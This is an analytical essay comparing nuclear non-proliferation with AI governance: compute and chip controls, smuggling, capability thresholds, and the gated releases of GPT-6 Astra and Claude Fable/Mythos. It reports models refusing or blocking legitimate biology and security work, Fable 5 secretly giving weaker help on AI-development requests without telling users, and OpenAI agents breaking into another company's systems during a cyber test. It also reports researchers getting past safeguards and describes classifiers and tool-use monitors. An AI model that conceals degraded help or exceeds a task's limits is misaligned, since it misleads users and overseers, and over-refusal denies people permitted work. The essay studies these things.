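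Kroenig finds that NPT members were less likely to acquire a bomb, while Brown and Kaplow find that membership had no significant effect on whether a country had a weapons programme after 1972. Neither result is much of a guide to the treaty's own influence, because countries with no interest in weapons were the most willing to join. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and Iraq, Libya and North Korea joined but secretly broke their promises. The treaty probably helped to restrain undecided governments, but it did little to restrain those that had already decided to cheat.

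These explanations overlap too much to isolate the effect of restrictions on technology. An ally's guarantee reduces the value of a bomb, export controls make one harder to build, and the threat of sanctions discourages governments from trying. A government that loses interest for any of these reasons will look like one that never wanted a bomb. The restrictions probably mattered most for countries that were interested but hesitant, because they delayed weapons programs and gave other governments time to discover them and respond.

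### Results on the three tests

The strategy did well on the diversion test. India is the only clear failure among the ten weapon states, and it used a research reactor that had no inspectors. As far as anyone knows, no country has made a bomb with material from an imported power reactor under IAEA safeguards. But North Korea reprocessed fuel that inspectors had been monitoring, and a country with an imported reactor and a reprocessing plant could do the same.

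The strategy did worse at limiting the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, which it failed to keep among the first few countries; 31 obtained one or the other. The spread was partly reversible, however. About 15 countries still have an enrichment or reprocessing plant: the nine with nuclear weapons and the six others named above. The number of countries with one has fallen even though the technology is older and easier to copy, which suggests that commercial and political pressure achieved more than secrecy.

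The policy has benefited countries that wanted electricity. Most countries with power reactors have neither enrichment nor reprocessing technology, and they lose little by buying their fuel. Many countries signed agreements on nuclear power but never built a reactor, though the high cost of construction is a more likely reason than the restrictions on fuel technology. The policy has done less for governments that wanted an export industry or independence from foreign suppliers. Brazil and Iran paid for their own centrifuges to get that independence, and South Korea is still negotiating for it.

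## Proposals to share AI's benefits while controlling its inputs

Nuclear suppliers could sell a reactor without selling the plants that make bomb material. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have looked for a similar dividing line in how companies build AI models. To train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, a developer runs huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips for months. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which anyone with a copy can run on far fewer chips. The writers want many countries to share the benefits of these models, but they worry that future models could help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, or could escape their operators' control.

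### Training compared with enrichment

Most of the proposals focus on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that governments can detect compute because large training runs need big data centres, and can deny it to particular users because chips are physical objects. They can also measure it, and a few companies control the supply. Data, algorithms and weights are harder to control because they are much easier to copy.

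In an appendix, the paper compares training a model with enriching uranium. In the main version of the comparison, chips correspond to uranium, but in a footnote they correspond to centrifuges.

| Nuclear fuel cycle | Main version | Footnote version |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium before enrichment | Chips | Data |
| Centrifuge | No counterpart | Chip |
| Enrichment plant | No counterpart | Data centre |
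| Enrichment | Training | Training |
| Low-enriched or highly enriched uranium | Model below or above some level of ability | The same |

The footnote's comparison of chips to centrifuges fits better. A chip, like a centrifuge, is not used up by its work, and its owner can switch it from harmless to dangerous work without changing the machine. The choice of comparison matters for policy because nuclear suppliers sell reactor fuel to almost any customer that accepts safeguards but sell centrifuges to hardly anyone. If chips are like centrifuges, a government that exports them under inspection is offering the equivalent of equipment that nuclear suppliers have mostly refused to sell.

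The footnote version also suggests the number of arithmetic operations in a training run as a counterpart to the separative work unit. In 2023 President Biden set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, in an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues assume that an Nvidia H100, a leading chip at the time, can do 990 trillion operations a second and that training achieves about 30 percent of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take 94 million chip-hours, or about 43,000 chips for 90 days.

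Like breakout time, this figure assumes that everything works. It is also less stable, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, while the separative work needed to reach 90 percent uranium-235 never changes.

Sastry and colleagues point out several limits of their comparison. A capable model has many uses, unlike enriched uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards can't find them with radiation detectors. Nuclear controls also took decades of crises and hard bargaining to develop.

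The nuclear comparison is weakest for models whose weights are published. Libya's experience suggests that a bomb design is of little use without bomb material, but someone who downloads a model's weights already has a trained model. The authors therefore want controls in place before the most dangerous models become widely available.

### Three versions of the bargain

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) takes its name and general idea from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" among chip exporters. O'Keefe and Belfield also co-wrote the compute paper, so the three works are not independent support for the comparison. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from terrorists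 and small hostile states.

| Proposal | Who gets access | What they give up | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | Member states, which also share AI's benefits | The freedom to leave frontier AI unregulated; states that gain most from AI also pay | National regulators, an international body and other members |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | States whose regulation of frontier AI meets an international standard | The freedom to leave frontier AI unregulated or unmonitored | A new International AI Agency |
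| Chip tracking by Hendrycks and colleagues | Buyers with a licence or an exemption | Secrecy about where their chips are, and unreported resale | Exporting governments, helped by features in the chips |

O'Keefe proposes that member states commit to safety regulation, benefit-sharing and non-proliferation. They would test frontier models for dangerous abilities, regulate those that posed a global risk, and leave other models to each country's own law. Poorer members could choose among cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity and cash. Members would deny states outside the scheme advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models.

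This offer is backed by the threat of expulsion. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain, so an expelled state would have trouble replacing what it lost. But O'Keefe also worries that a state could take its share of chips and weights and then leave. He has good reason to worry, since India kept the CIRUS reactor after its 1974 nuclear test and North Korea left the NPT with 8,000 fuel rods.

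Belfield's partial answer is that advanced chips go out of date within a few years, or even months, so nobody can usefully stockpile them. A state that loses its supply soon falls behind the frontier. Uranium can be stockpiled, so its suppliers lack this advantage. However, a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains just as dangerous after a better model appears, so losing access to new chips hurts a government that wants to compete more than one that wants a particular weapon.

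The Secure Chips Agreement copies Article III of the NPT, which makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. It would begin with a registry of advanced chips, based on reports from as few as six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits and security features on the chips would follow. In the last phase, exporters would refuse to supply large quantities of chips to any state that did not meet the International AI Agency's standards.

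Belfield accepts that the agreement could look as unequal as the NPT and that chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He replies that American controls already exclude some countries, and that his scheme would give them a way to regain access. This is a fair answer for countries that could meet the standards, but a weaker one for China, because he expects the agency to consist of American allies, at least at first. France's absence from the first committee of nuclear exporters caused a similar problem.

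Neither O'Keefe nor Belfield asks members to give up training frontier models, so their terms are more generous than the gold standard, at least on paper. But Belfield foresees training runs that cost tens of billions of dollars, which few countries could afford.

CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, makes recommendations that are closer to selling reactor fuel. It recommends that the United States help partners obtain useful AI applications, partly so that they want less frontier compute of their own. It also supports data centres in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, under safeguards that keep either country from overtaking the United States in AI. This approach should suit governments that mainly want AI for hospitals or offices, but those that want independence have the same reason to refuse it that some governments had for refusing foreign nuclear fuel.

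The chip-tracking plan by Hendrycks and colleagues involves less of a bargain. They expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that seems to aim at dominance. For everyone else, sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still where the owner said. Software built into a chip could estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring signal delays, and shut the chip down if it crossed a forbidden border. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

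They cite the NPT as a precedent for the powers uniting to keep bomb material from terrorists, but the treaty restrains states. Their other example is a better match. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material because neither wanted it stolen. The two governments did not first have to agree on which countries deserved the technology. A plan that also covers "small pariah states" would have to settle that question, and it would face the same complaints of discrimination that the nuclear suppliers faced.

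### American chip controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration extended export controls to most of the world. Its "AI diffusion rule" sorted countries into three groups, with almost no restrictions on close allies, and covered the weights of advanced models as well as chips. The Trump administration planned to repeal the rule before it took effect that May and replace it with something simpler, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

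Goods can change hands after a lawful sale. Khan's network exploited this weakness in export controls on centrifuge parts, and controls on chips share it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the American controls depend on three abilities they do not provide: checking who uses a chip after its sale, noticing when it passes through a third country, and stopping a banned user from renting equivalent compute.

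*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The smugglers used false shipping papers to hide where the chips were going.

Assuming a round price of $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips. If all of them worked together at the H100's speed, they would take about five months to do the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and two years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. The network was too small to keep a developer at the frontier but large enough to reproduce an older model. It was only one network, so the figure is a minimum for total smuggling. Belfield's 2024 judgement that diversion was "relatively small and insignificant" now looks less well supported.

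Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues more broadly that restrictions without a supervised alternative push demand towards smugglers, foreign providers and unmonitored use, where regulators see less. He notes that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. For many of the rest, a model they can download and run themselves is the most practical way to avoid depending on foreign providers. The smuggling case only partly supports his first claim, because it shows that some buyers evaded the controls but not how many gave up.

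### The missing "weapons-grade" threshold

A bargain over dangerous technology has to specify what is dangerous. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology whose value rises gradually with performance, and that a single old AI model doesn't change a country's position in the world the way a single old nuclear bomb does. In discussing Atoms for Peace, Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and her co-author argue that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade uranium, so a supplier can't easily say which models a customer may have.

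The contrast with bombs is sound, but the nuclear controls in question mostly concern enrichment and reprocessing, where danger also increases gradually. Governments have still negotiated caps on enrichment, but they had a measurable quantity that physicists could relate to a known result.

AI regulators have used training compute as a substitute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Belfield defends such thresholds because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, when thieves could already steal it. But Ansari notes that the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers models well behind the frontier. A threshold can also miss small specialised models such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins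 and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train.

Hatz and her co-author suggest defining the line by ability instead. They favour if-then commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without unnecessarily slowing new technology. A developer agrees in advance to take certain precautions if tests show that a model has a specific dangerous ability, such as giving a beginner real help in making a biological weapon. Until then, development continues.

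This line is closer to the danger than a count of chips or operations, but it is harder to inspect. An enrichment inspector can send a sample to a laboratory, while someone testing a model has to find the right questions, and a poor result may mean only that the tester asked the wrong ones. Regulators can combine the two approaches, using compute to choose which models to test and the test results to decide which to restrict. O'Keefe's plan already does this, so the missing threshold is a stronger objection to plans that would control only chips.

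In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz also gives the most general reply to critics of the nuclear comparison. The paper reviews 43 works and finds that many do not depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, some look for mistakes to avoid, and others cite the bold plans of the 1940s to show that governments have taken such ideas seriously before. Learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself. This is a good reason to study the history, but it does not justify copying the nuclear controls directly.

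AI Frontiers instead proposes as models the bodies that set standards for widely available products, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. These are better models for everyday uses of AI, where companies want official approval and customers want safe products. Such bodies would do less to restrain terrorist groups or hostile governments, which don't need approval.

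### Scarcity

An AI Frontiers essay argues that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, which it describes as scarce minerals. However, both are made in industrial plants, and the plants are what is scarce, though Kemp thinks most states could build centrifuges to enrich uranium.

Judging by the number of manufacturers, advanced chips are harder to obtain than nuclear equipment. According to Sastry and colleagues, each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chip production depend on a single company. TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and it relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

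The essay argues more convincingly that this concentration will not last. Chinese companies have a strong commercial reason to learn how to make advanced chips, and export controls strengthen it. The ability to make centrifuges also spread as ordinary manufacturing improved.

Even so, a latecomer to enrichment has less to achieve than a latecomer to chipmaking. A centrifuge from the 1960s can still enrich uranium for a bomb, but a chipmaker ten years behind can't support a frontier AI developer. However, Sastry and colleagues expect the compute needed for any fixed ability to fall, even as the compute needed to stay at the frontier rises. Chip controls should therefore delay a rival that wants the best model for longer than they delay someone who wants a model with one dangerous ability. This makes them more useful in military competition between states than against the terrorist threat that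 Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise.

### Detection

A large training run is much easier to detect than a secret centrifuge plant. The 43,000 chips in the earlier example would draw about 30 megawatts at 700 watts each, excluding cooling. That is roughly a thousand times what a centrifuge plant needs to make material for one bomb a year, and closer to the consumption of the old gaseous diffusion plants. Belfield mentions a possible training run in 2030 that would need 5 gigawatts.

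Nuclear inspectors lost much of this advantage when centrifuges arrived. AI inspectors could lose it too if developers learned to train with much less compute or to spread a training run over many small sites. Smaller models already take little power to train. BLOOM, an openly available language model from 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts during training.

Finding a data centre also reveals little about what its owner is doing there. Ansari points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation. Software that examines how the chips are working has recognised training with 95 percent accuracy, but only where the operator cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work.

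Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor or control compute through hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters inside chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work had begun when the assessment appeared in April 2026, the meters would be common between late 2031 and 2034. By then, chipmaking might no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to require them.

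Inspectors might not need tamper-proof chips. Ansari recommends making chips tamper-evident instead, so that an inspector can see if someone has interfered with them, as with an IAEA seal. Hatz's review cites a study by Baker that is also fairly optimistic about verification, if inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods early. These arguments apply to declared data centres, not to smuggled chips.

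### Copying a model

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States did, and Iran took 19 years to get from centrifuge blueprints to a working cascade. AI developers have caught up much faster. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it said rivalled leading American systems. OpenAI had previewed o1, the model most often compared with R1, only four months earlier. R1 is also an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its weights and anyone can copy, run and modify it.

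Gomes takes DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that export controls alone can't prevent the development of highly capable models. The comparison of R1 with closed models relied at first on DeepSeek's own claims, and one release does not establish a regular lag between closed and open-weight models. The lag also depends on whether companies choose to publish their weights. Where it is short, however, chip controls give governments little time to prepare.

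Using such models has also become easier. According to figures that Gomes cites, the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The Chinese Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026, included small versions and official instructions for running them on local machines. A government that can download a useful model for free has less reason to accept conditions in exchange for access, a problem that nuclear suppliers never faced because they did not have to compete with free fuel. Open-weight models therefore weaken the offer in Chips for Peace as well as its restrictions.

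Nuclear safeguards can detect stolen plutonium by auditing the owner's stock, because the stolen material will be missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a similar check would not reveal the theft. Each copy also works as well as the original, so one theft can supply any number of users.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat securing model weights and tracking chips as separate tasks. In 2024, Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels. That level should stop criminal groups but not the most capable governments.

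Governments can sometimes reverse the spread of nuclear material, as when Iran shipped more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia under the 2015 nuclear deal. But nobody can recall an AI model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. A company can avoid this problem by keeping the weights on its own computers and selling only access to the model, unless someone steals the weights or publishes an equally capable model.

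## Selling AI models while withholding dangerous abilities

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can choose which of the model's abilities to sell. In September 2026 two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, released their most capable models this way. Any paying customer can use the models for programming and office work, but only customers the company has vetted can use them for advanced hacking or, in Anthropic's case, for professional biology. This is the closest practice in AI to supplying a reactor without an enrichment plant.

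### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rates its models on its own scale, the Preparedness Framework. A model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra this rating, a first for the company's models. With relaxed safeguards, Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it also tested Astra on 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported.

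OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, and planned to give paying ChatGPT users and software developers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The version on general sale can review code for security weaknesses but will not write programs that exploit them, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. At launch, OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to Daybreak's Blue tier.

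OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak's two tiers. Blue gives security teams the general models with looser safeguards. Red gives them models that are specially trained for cybersecurity and refuse fewer requests. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors what they do, limits them to approved uses and makes them sign legal declarations.

For everyone else, OpenAI relies on several layers of protection. It trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, screens traffic with separate programs called classifiers, and looks for misuse afterwards. It sets a stricter limit for accounts it considers risky. Whenever Astra uses tools, another monitor checks whether it is exceeding its instructions, at a "significant compute cost", according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

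### Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic sells one model in two versions that differ only in their safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 is on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as having "identical model weights".

For cybersecurity, a detector reads Fable's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A second model then judges the flagged conversations. On most interfaces, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests in Fable's place, and Opus 5 does the same for biology. The filter fired so consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests that Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, so the general public in effect gets Fable's programming ability without its greater hacking ability.

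Anthropic's limits on Fable are fairly detailed. Fable may look for flaws in source code, the text programmers write, because defenders usually have it. It may not look for flaws in finished programs, which is more often an attacker's method. It also may not write exploits or carry out penetration tests, in which a security firm tries to break into a client's system with permission. In biology, it answers medical and classroom questions but not professional research requests in fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design.

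Anthropic also tries to stop distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Fable's answers. The competitor could then release a model with the copied abilities but without safeguards, somewhat as a reactor's owner could recover plutonium from spent fuel.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld from most customers | Exploit writing and other advanced cyber work | Exploit writing, penetration testing, searching finished programs for flaws, professional biology |
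| Effect of a block | The model refuses, or the task pauses or stops | A weaker Claude model usually answers |
| Who could get more at launch | A small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow | A set of US organisations, through Mythos 5.1 |
| Company's own cyber rating | Critical | Lower of two risk tiers |

The two companies withhold similar cyber abilities from models they rate very differently. Each company wrote its own rating scale, so a government can't tell from the ratings which model is more dangerous. The ratings are also little help in finding the common threshold that a nuclear-style bargain would need.

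Anthropic vets biologists and security specialists through separate programmes. When it released Mythos 5.1, it had enrolled its first biologists with help from the US government, but the cyber programme did not yet include the model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the company was working with the government to admit more American and foreign partners. Until Anthropic admits them, foreign laboratories and banks can't get the full model, however trustworthy they are. South Korea made a similar complaint about reprocessing in 1975.

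One Anthropic product avoids part of this problem. Claude Security uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, and any company with a Claude Enterprise subscription can buy it. The customer gets the results of the restricted ability without using it directly, much as a power company buys enriched uranium without owning a centrifuge. This is safe only if customers scan code they are responsible for, since a list of flaws would also help an attacker.

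### How much use the filters catch

When Anthropic launched the previous version, Fable 5, in June 2026, the model's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In the rest, customers got effectively the same performance as Mythos users. This is the broadest published figure, and it includes both requests that Anthropic meant to block and harmless ones that it blocked by mistake.

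Fable 5 also had a less visible restriction on work to develop AI models. It answered such requests but was designed to give weaker help without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Critics objected more to the secrecy than to the share of traffic affected, because customers who don't know about a restriction can't work around it or choose another product.

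Anthropic has since narrowed its filters. In August it began diverting about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. In September it said that users of its programming tool would see about 60 percent fewer cyber interventions per session. Part of the second reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable search source code for flaws. Customers cannot work out from either percentage how many legitimate requests the filters still stop.

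The companies' launch announcements don't give that number. Anthropic tested how often the model refuses harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and it refused none when used directly and 0.34 percent on the company's website. But the test measured only the model's own refusals, because Anthropic ran it without the classifiers, which cause most of the complaints. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models, also in tests that exclude the outer safeguards. With those safeguards in place, OpenAI expects more "friction" than it wants, even in some long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

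A programming benchmark gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance for ordinary customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, scored 55.8 percent. The two are the same model, so the safeguards probably explain most of the gap. Fable 5 had scored 42.0 percent, so customers using Fable 5.1 with its safeguards still got most of the improvement over the previous version.

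For most users, then, the loss looks small, as it is for countries that give up enrichment. But the average loss across sessions can be small even if a few professions lose a lot. The average also leaves out people who have stopped trying: a biologist who knows that Fable will pass her questions to a weaker model has little reason to open a session. A country without centrifuges can still buy enriched uranium from someone else, but a specialist whom the developer has not approved can't buy the missing ability from that developer.

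### Security specialists and biologists

OpenAI has measured how often its models complete advanced cyber requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, completed 1.5 percent of them, and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. OpenAI chose requests that ordinary models would refuse, so these figures are weak evidence of how the models perform on routine security work. But a firm that tests defences by attacking them would find the general model almost useless for this kind of task.

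Customers have also had trouble with refusals. The security company SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort, and that fewer refusals helped its researchers keep going. OpenAI chose this testimonial for its announcement, but independent reports agree that refusals were a problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that refusals had forced it to use an alternative.

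In a sample of purely defensive programming work, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5, but still more than the weaker Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. A defender may therefore reasonably choose one of the weaker models because it interrupts less often.

Biologists lose more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Even after the August changes, it says, the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe': Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

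Useful and harmful biology can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to prevent. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A filter that checks only the request for help with such a step can't easily separate useful purposes from harmful ones.

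The ability that Anthropic withholds may be very valuable. When Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 biological targets, an early step in making many medicines, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic says is typical. Two outside organisations checked the designs in the laboratory, but Anthropic chose the task and published the result. Designs that work at this early stage are also a long way from being approved drugs. Even so, the result suggests that the biology restriction withholds more value than the share of sessions it affects would indicate.

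Anthropic defends its filters by saying that without them it would have had to withhold Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months. In April 2026 it had released its first model of this class only to a limited group of security and infrastructure organisations. Two months later the filters allowed it to sell a successor to the public. On this view the restrictions have increased the technology's overall benefit, though biologists have mostly had to wait for it.

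Enforcement places some burden on all customers. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping every customer's traffic for 30 days to investigate misuse, which was awkward for businesses with confidential data. In September it let eligible customers opt out until it could offer a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. It developed that system with more than 100 customers, which suggests that the concern was common.

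### The shutdown of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government put export controls on it and on Mythos 5. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

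Anthropic argued that the problem had been minor. In its own tests, several weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the technique had not exposed anything that only Mythos could do. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but researchers at the US Department of Commerce also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. Anthropic still trained a stricter classifier to block the technique, and admitted that the classifier would flag more harmless programming work.

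For nearly three weeks, people who had never asked for anything dangerous lost access to the whole product. Something similar happened to enrichment customers in 1974, when the United States stopped taking their orders. A power company can protect itself by storing several years of fuel, but nobody can stockpile access to a model that runs on someone else's computers. The shutdown therefore gives foreign governments a good reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve, even if it is worse.

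### What a filter can't do

A reactor can't enrich uranium, but Astra and Fable still have the abilities that their developers withhold. Their customers are therefore more like buyers of a black-box enrichment plant, whose machines are sealed. An AI supplier has more control than a nuclear one because the model never leaves the supplier's premises. The supplier can tighten the rules within days or close a customer's account, whereas a government can't easily take back a plant it has built abroad.

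But filters sometimes fail. In OpenAI's tests with requests designed to defeat the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Fortune points out that Astra still didn't refuse the other 8.5 percent, though the other layers may stop some of these in practice. Outside testers found no general way past Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, although a few narrow attempts partly succeeded. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, and aims to make misuse slow and expensive enough to catch before it spreads.

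The classifiers are also separate from the model, so a thief who copied the weights could run the model without them. The developer's own staff also use versions with fewer safeguards for research and testing. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the danger came from inside the company, where limits on customers do not apply. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls.

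### Taking the ability out

A developer could try to make a model more like a reactor by leaving dangerous material out of its training data or by training dangerous skills away afterwards. Neither release tests this approach. Anthropic left the abilities in the weights that Fable and Mythos share, and Astra showed its full hacking skill as soon as OpenAI relaxed the safeguards.

A model trained to refuse a request may still be able to fulfil it. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the additional training raised the share of advanced requests it completed from 1.5 to 95.0 percent. The training apparently mainly made the model more willing to help, since its skill improved much less. It did better than Sol at some specialised tasks but worse at finding and reporting flaws in one test, and it stayed below the Critical level.

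Developers may not be able to remove a dangerous skill cleanly. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The model beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this task. If such a skill comes from general scientific reasoning, leaving dangerous topics out of the training data may not prevent it.

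Other results are more encouraging, because they show that two models can have nearly the same general ability and differ widely in one dangerous skill. Anthropic's index of overall ability gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 162.0 and Opus 5 a score of 160.7, which is well within the margin of error. The two models also found flaws in open-source software about equally often, in 78.7 and 79.4 percent of trials. But when Anthropic asked them to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, Mythos succeeded in 98.0 percent of trials and Opus in 52.4 percent.

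This comparison supports Anthropic's decision to let Fable find flaws but not exploit them. It is weaker evidence about removing a skill from a model, because it compares two finished models. A proper test would remove the skill from one model, then measure which other abilities the model lost and how much work it took to restore the skill.

The answer matters most for open-weight models, because their developers can't impose a filter on copies other people run. Companies that sell access have a commercial reason to leave the skill in. If OpenAI or Anthropic removed it, they would have nothing extra to offer the security teams and drug researchers they now vet.
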